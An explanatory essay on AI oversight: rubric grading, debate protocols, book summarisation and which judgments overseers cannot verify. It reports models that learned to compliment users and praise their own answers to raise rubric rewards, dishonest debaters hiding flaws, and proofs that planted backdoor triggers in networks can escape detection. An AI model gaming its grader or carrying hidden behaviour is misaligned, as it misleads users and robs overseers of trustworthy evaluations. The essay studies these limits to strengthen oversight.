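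These numbers show that experts can write a usable set of criteria for many complex tasks without an exponential blowup. But the experts stopped dividing the task when they thought a grader could judge the remaining parts. Deciding whether a program implements a method correctly, or whether an answer expresses the right amount of uncertainty, may still take a lot of expertise. When a language model does the grading, the rubric replaces one large learned evaluation with hundreds of small ones. It helps that an overseer can inspect each small verdict separately, but she still has to trust it or check it herself.

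Both projects compared their automatic graders with people. They used F1, a score between 0 and 1 that penalises a grader both for passing work that should fail and for failing work that should pass. OpenAI reported an F1 of 0.83 for its best PaperBench grader against the decisions of human experts. As a grader for HealthBench, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on a version of F1 that averages the scores for pass and fail verdicts, similar to the agreement between individual physicians. Breaking a judgment into criteria evidently doesn't stop physicians from disagreeing. This makes the HealthBench score hard to interpret, because no grader can agree with all of them when they differ on whether an answer meets a criterion.

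A rubric can give the wrong overall verdict even when every criterion is graded correctly. Suppose a rubric has 250 criteria of equal weight, and an agent meets all but one, scoring 99.6%. If the missed criterion was to keep the test data out of training, the agent's results may be worthless. In the terms used for debate, the score is robust, since a few grading mistakes barely change it, but the claim that the agent has reproduced the paper is brittle. The rubric's writers can address this by making some criteria mandatory, but only if they anticipate which mistakes would invalidate the results.

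### Training on rubrics

Developers also use rubrics as rewards, so training can reward a system for exploiting weaknesses in the rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with a holistic one, in which a language model gives each answer a single overall score. Training with rubrics improved results on a set of HealthBench questions by up to 28% relative to the holistic method. However, HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so the test probably favours a system trained that way.

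The best-performing reward in that study came from showing a language model the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, so the last step was a learned evaluation rather than a sum with fixed weights. This seems to conflict with Dawes's finding that people should leave the adding to a formula. One possible explanation is that a language model doesn't get tired or bored as a clinician does, which leaves less inconsistency for a formula to remove. A rubric's weights may also be wrong for a particular answer, and a model that reads the whole answer can adjust for that.

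Systems can also learn to satisfy the grader without improving the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues describe models that began to open their answers by complimenting the user's question and to praise the answer itself. The team added a rule against such behaviour. Such rules work for tricks somebody has noticed, and each lengthens the rubric only slightly. The psychological studies don't show how many rules would be enough, because Goldberg's patients weren't trying to raise their scores on his formula.

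### Summarising a book in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested a decomposition on a task where the parts clearly depend on each other. GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time, so they trained it to summarise short sections of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge a summary of one section without having read the rest of the book.

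Such a method takes a modest number of steps. If a book has 100,000 words and each step turns 1,000 words into 100, the first round takes 100 steps, the second takes 10 and the last takes one. This is a tree with ten branches at each node and a depth of two. A book ten times longer needs one more level, and the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the book's length.

The quality of the summaries was less encouraging. People who had read the books gave only about 5% of the model's summaries a 6 out of 7, which was about the average score for human-written ones. Many of the others read like lists of events. One difficulty is that a section's importance may depend on something much later. If a character pockets a key in chapter two and uses it in chapter thirty, a summariser that sees only chapter two is likely to leave the key out, and the later rounds can't recover it. The method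 saved work by passing on only a short summary at each step, but for some books a short summary written without knowing the ending isn't enough.

Systems no longer need to work this way, because several current models can take in around a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, enough for nearly any novel. Information no longer has to be lost between rounds, although a model can still miss a detail in a text it has processed in full.

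Checking the result remains a separate problem. In *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues hired readers of 26 recently published books to check model-written summaries of them. These summaries were still made by combining summaries of sections. The readers checked 3,158 claims and found that about 90% of those by the best model were faithful to the book. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But splitting a summary into claims helps a reader find false statements more than omissions. If a summary leaves out the key but says nothing false, every claim in it will pass, and only someone who knows the whole story will notice that the key is missing.

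## Which oversight judgments stay out of reach

An overseer may be unable to get a readable argument for a verdict because the argument requires an exponential search, because it rests on a huge body of evidence, or because nobody knows how to break the judgment into steps. These problems are easy to confuse, but only the first is exponential, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Three sources of infeasibility

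In an *exponential search*, the number of steps multiplies each time the question gets slightly bigger. If an overseer has to try settings one by one to confirm that no setting of 100 switches obeys a list of rules, each extra switch doubles her work. Pruning, splitting and lemmas help. If a setting that obeys the rules does exist, whoever finds it can show it to her.

With a *huge body of evidence*, checking time grows only in proportion to the amount of evidence. Suppose a network has learned a rule of thumb from a million labelled scans, and the only reason to believe the rule is that it fits them. An overseer who looks at each scan for a minute needs about 16,700 hours, the same as for the million leaves of the depth-6 tree. But adding one level makes that tree ten times larger, while adding ten scans takes only ten more minutes.

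Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving use learned heuristics to show a limit of their own debate protocols. In those protocols, the debaters' work grows slightly faster than the length of the full human-checkable argument. In their example, this argument is about as long as a language model's training set, but the model has learned a heuristic that gives the answer in far fewer steps. The guarantee still holds, but nobody can use it. If the training set has ten trillion words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 330,000 working years to read an argument of that length. The model may not be able to produce the argument either, because it can learn a rule from examples without remembering which ones supported it.

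Sampling helps when each example is evidence on its own, since a few hundred random scans show roughly how often the rule works. It helps less when the evidence is interdependent. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes mentions Christiano's example of a model that learns two languages from separate texts without seeing any translations. The model may know what a word means, but its evidence comes from thousands of sentences that each contribute a little, and a person must already know the other words in a sentence to interpret it.

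When no decomposition is known, nobody can estimate the number of steps. The extended Church-Turing argument implies that a person could in principle simulate the system's computation, but the simulation needn't contain any reasons. Jacob Pfau, commenting on the same post, suggests testing debate on questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where only the debaters can see the textbook. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the proof doesn't settle the question. The debaters then have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau finds it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

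Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from data. Debate is designed to check step-by-step reasoning. Exponential search can make such reasoning too long, but the other two problems arise mainly with knowledge learned from data, where perhaps nobody has ever gone through the steps.

### Verdicts on eight judgments

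The table sorts eight judgments by how far an overseer could check them. A judgment *only looks infeasible* if she can check an adequate written argument for it with the resources she has. It is *feasible down to learned leaves* if she can write out the upper part of the tree but must rely on trained intuition for some of the leaves. It is *plausibly infeasible* if no known method gives her an argument she could check with those resources, though nobody has proved that no such method exists.

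| Judgment | Main obstacle | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Length when fully expanded | Only looks infeasible | Evidence |
| Claim backed by many independent studies | Number of studies | Only looks infeasible | Proof that sampling works; inference that the studies are independent |
| Software change with tests | Requirements that the tests miss | Feasible down to learned leaves | Evidence for ordinary code; inference for hostile code |
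| Diagnosis from an image | No decomposition of what the expert sees | Feasible down to learned leaves | Evidence from a few studies |
| Draft law that may hide a grant of power | Combinations of clauses chosen by the drafter | Feasible down to learned leaves, given an equally skilled critic | Inference |
| Long conjunctive engineering argument | Every step must be right | Plausibly infeasible | Proof that sampling fails; inference that no better argument exists |
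| Forecast from experience | Huge body of evidence, no known decomposition | Plausibly infeasible | Inference |
| Absence of hidden behaviour in a trained network | Exponential search over inputs | Plausibly infeasible | Proof for planted behaviour; inference for ordinary networks |

### Proofs and bodies of research

Mathematical proofs are usually brittle, and Barnes and Christiano point out that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. Brittleness matters much less when a program checks every step, and lemmas keep the number of steps manageable. The acknowledgements of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* credit the proof checker Lean with showing that Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof was incomplete.

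A sound proof checker rejects invalid steps even if a hostile system wrote the proof. The overseer still has to read the definitions and the final statement herself. This may take a minute for a theorem about whole numbers, but a statement that a large program is secure may be long and hard to get right.

An overseer can check a claim that rests on many studies without reading them all. Suppose, as in the earlier example of 99 studies, a debater names two thirds of them as supporting her when fewer than half do. Checking one of the named studies at random has at least a one in four chance of catching her, and eleven random checks have about a 96% chance, whether there are 99 studies or 99,000. At a day per study, eleven checks take about two working weeks. The overseer can also examine a sampled study in more detail, for instance by asking how the researchers chose their participants and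 whether the reported figures follow from the data.

This shows whether the studies say what the debater claims, but they could still all be wrong for the same reason. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, the errors of any two studies have the same correlation r, and n studies are worth

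n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, 99 studies are worth about nine, and no number of further studies can bring the total above ten.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note by a self-described newcomer, describes an extreme case that is easy to verify. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all 99 studies share a fatal flaw, and otherwise they are all correct. Each study then has a 5% chance of being wrong, and so does the majority. If the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than one time in 10^30. An overseer who knows only how often single studies are wrong can't tell whether their errors are shared or independent.

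Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence. They leave open whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if the pieces are independent. The judges may also share a bias. Irving gives the example that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, and many organisations plan to use methods like debate to oversee automated safety research. If the same optimism affects every leaf judgment, a larger sample won't correct it.

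### Software, images and laws

*Avoiding Obfuscation* illustrates debate with a pull request, a proposed change to a program. One AI system writes the change, and another claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function's steps to show that the value is right. The second disputes a step that calls a code library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second then objects that the live program uses a different version. A person can check which version the program uses without understanding the rest of the change.

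This works if the reviewing system can find the bug. Brown-Cohen and Irving also describe a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. An overseer can refuse such code and ask for small functions with tests, which restricts the AI system's choice to programs that are easier to check.

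Each test a change passes adds some evidence for it, but tests don't cover everything a reviewer cares about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied changes written by AI agents for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems with automated tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 of these changes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, after adjusting for noise in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what AI systems can do.

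Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change. Such tests can fail a different solution that works equally well. A test result is therefore a leaf judgment that someone may need to check.

Much of what reviewers look for beyond the tests fits on a short list. *SWE-Gate* (2026) is a set of 303 repair tasks from 75 Python projects, each with requirements of the kind a code reviewer might impose. The requirements concern error handling in 152 tasks and data formats and types in 143 (one task can involve several concerns). Others cover compatibility, performance and the release of resources such as open files. An overseer can use these categories as a checklist, but she may still need an experienced programmer to judge whether a program reports a particular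 failure in the right way. A bug that someone has deliberately hidden is harder, and is more like hidden behaviour in a network.

For a diagnosis from an image, the explicit part of the tree is even smaller. In the biopsy study that Dawes cites, doctors recorded a handful of features and a formula combined them. Such a short list leaves little to prune or reuse. The difficulty is in judging the individual leaves, because a pathologist may be unable to write a rule for "these cells look abnormal" that matches her own judgments. She learned to see it from a large body of evidence, without following steps that anyone had written down.

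It helps the overseer that patients don't design their illnesses to fool the doctor and that later tests often show who was right. She can therefore measure how accurate each leaf judgment is, though a new scanner may change the images enough to make those measurements out of date. The evidence for this verdict is mainly the biopsy study and the experiments with small image patches, and neither shows how much further someone could break down the features.

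Draft laws are harder to check because the author may be an opponent. Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* describes how the New York official Robert Moses gained enormous power without holding elected office. Moses was an expert drafter who knew where to place a few key phrases in a bill. Legislators sponsored and passed his bills without realising how much power they were giving him. If an AI system drafted laws, an overseer would seem to need expert lawyers to read every line to rule out similar hidden grants of power.

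A bill with 300 clauses has 44,850 pairs of clauses, and checking each pair for a minute would take about four and a half working months. If the danger appears only when three clauses combine, there are about 4.5 million sets to check, which would take 37 working years at the same rate. Most clauses have nothing to do with each other, so a lawyer can skip nearly all of these combinations and start with the clauses that let someone spend money, take property or appoint officials. But she can't treat the bill as self-contained, because a clause that lets a commission acquire land "in the manner provided by" an older statute can look harmless if she doesn't read that statute.

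A hidden grant of power is easy to explain once someone has found it, but the claim that a bill contains none is brittle. In the factoring example, neither debater knows where the flaw is, whereas a drafter like Moses knows which phrase matters. The hope is that a critic with the same skills would find it too. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where a flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory assumes they have the same heuristics, for instance because they are the same model. He thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if Bob can also see her thoughts or the context she works from, but said this would fail if she were a much different or stronger model.

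The cost also depends on how many bills need checking. A legislature can pay twenty lawyers to spend a month on one important bill. A developer who wants training labels for ten thousand bills can't do this for each one, and debate would save the most in that situation.

### Engineering arguments, forecasts and hidden behaviour

A conjunctive argument works only if every step is right. Suppose the argument that a chemical plant is safe has 5,000 steps. At one minute each, an overseer could read them in about 83 hours, so there is no exponential blowup. But if she wants at most a 5% chance of accepting any false step, and the chances of error on each step add up, her chance of error on each step can be at most 1 in 100,000. The physics debates often required 99% certainty, and even that was probably too much to expect.

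A random sample will usually miss a single flaw among 5,000 steps, so checking one doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues' lower bound shows that no other way of choosing steps does much better if the overseer can learn about the leaves only by judging them.

Engineers can get around this by reusing tested components and letting software check calculations, which removes many human judgments. They can also change the plant so that its safety no longer depends on every part. If two shutdown systems each fail in one emergency out of 100, and their failures are independent, both fail in only one out of 10,000. The verdict in the table applies when the design is fixed and many steps require human judgment. It is partly an inference because somebody might still find a shorter or more robust argument for the same plant.

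A forecast based on experience may not come with a written argument. For example, a model might predict that a business plan will make money because it resembles plans that did well. An overseer can list and weight the factors that seem relevant, and the studies of clinicians and admissions committees suggest that the formula may do as well as an expert. But the formula would replace the model's judgment without explaining it, and it might leave out whatever made this plan unusual.

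The overseer can judge a model's short-range forecasts by its record. If the model has made 300 predictions with 90% confidence, about 270 should have come true. She has no such record for a unique decision with distant effects, and a step-by-step argument for the model's judgment may be as long as the experience behind it. Barnes and Christiano's view that experts can be justifiably confident for reasons they can't write out gives this conclusion some general support, but nobody has measured how often it applies to forecasts.

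If the model picks the plan with the highest predicted profit out of thousands, it will tend to pick one whose profit it has overestimated, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. A good record on ordinary plans then makes the model look more reliable than it is on the plans it recommends.

Showing that a trained network has no hidden behaviour combines several of these difficulties. The claim covers every possible input, and one bad response refutes it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens. Testing 300 random prompts may show that bad behaviour is rare, but it will almost certainly miss a response that depends on one secret phrase. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) uses a cryptographic method of disguising programs to prove that, in the general case, planted behaviour can escape every efficient method of detecting its trigger.

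That proof is about someone who deliberately plants the behaviour and disguises the program. A network trained in the ordinary way may have a structure that makes such behaviour easier to find, so the conclusion that it is out of reach in these networks is an inference. An overseer can demonstrate a trigger she has found by running the network once, but she has no comparably simple way to show that a network has no trigger.

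### Two readings of what remains

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument small or robust enough to verify, and they consider this a serious limit on oversight. They think that training a system to make such decisions requires overseers either to identify a restricted class of large arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or to find a reason to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying each verdict.

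Barnes still saw the problem in much the same way in 2025. She praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She hoped such arguments would turn out to be rare in practice. She also hoped for a protocol that can recognise when an argument follows the debaters' own understanding, so that they would easily know which branch contained any flaw. An overseer could then trust some arguments that are both long and brittle. Irving agreed with this analysis.

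*Avoiding Obfuscation* and Li and colleagues hold that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends delicately on many imprecise human judgments, and that a protocol that rejects such arguments therefore loses little that deserved trust.

A verdict may be more reliable than the written argument for it. Suppose a doctor's diagnoses are right 90% of the time, and she justifies one of them in 30 steps that must all be right. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole argument is right only about 55% of the time. An overseer should reject it as proof of the diagnosis, but the doctor's diagnoses are still right 90% of the time. An overseer who accepts only verdicts with good written arguments would lose that accuracy. To keep it, the overseer would have to rely on the doctor's record, and a one-off forecast or a new kind of AI system may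 not have one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests leaving proofs to Lean and noisier claims to debate. That would be enough if every relevant problem were one or the other, which the paper presents as an optimistic hope. The proof and the collection of studies fit this division well. The engineering argument doesn't, because it depends in a precise way on judgments that are imprecise. The claim that a law contains no hidden grant of power doesn't fit either. Barnes finds it easy to think of cases where the honest side has no compact and stable argument, but says they may be relatively rare.
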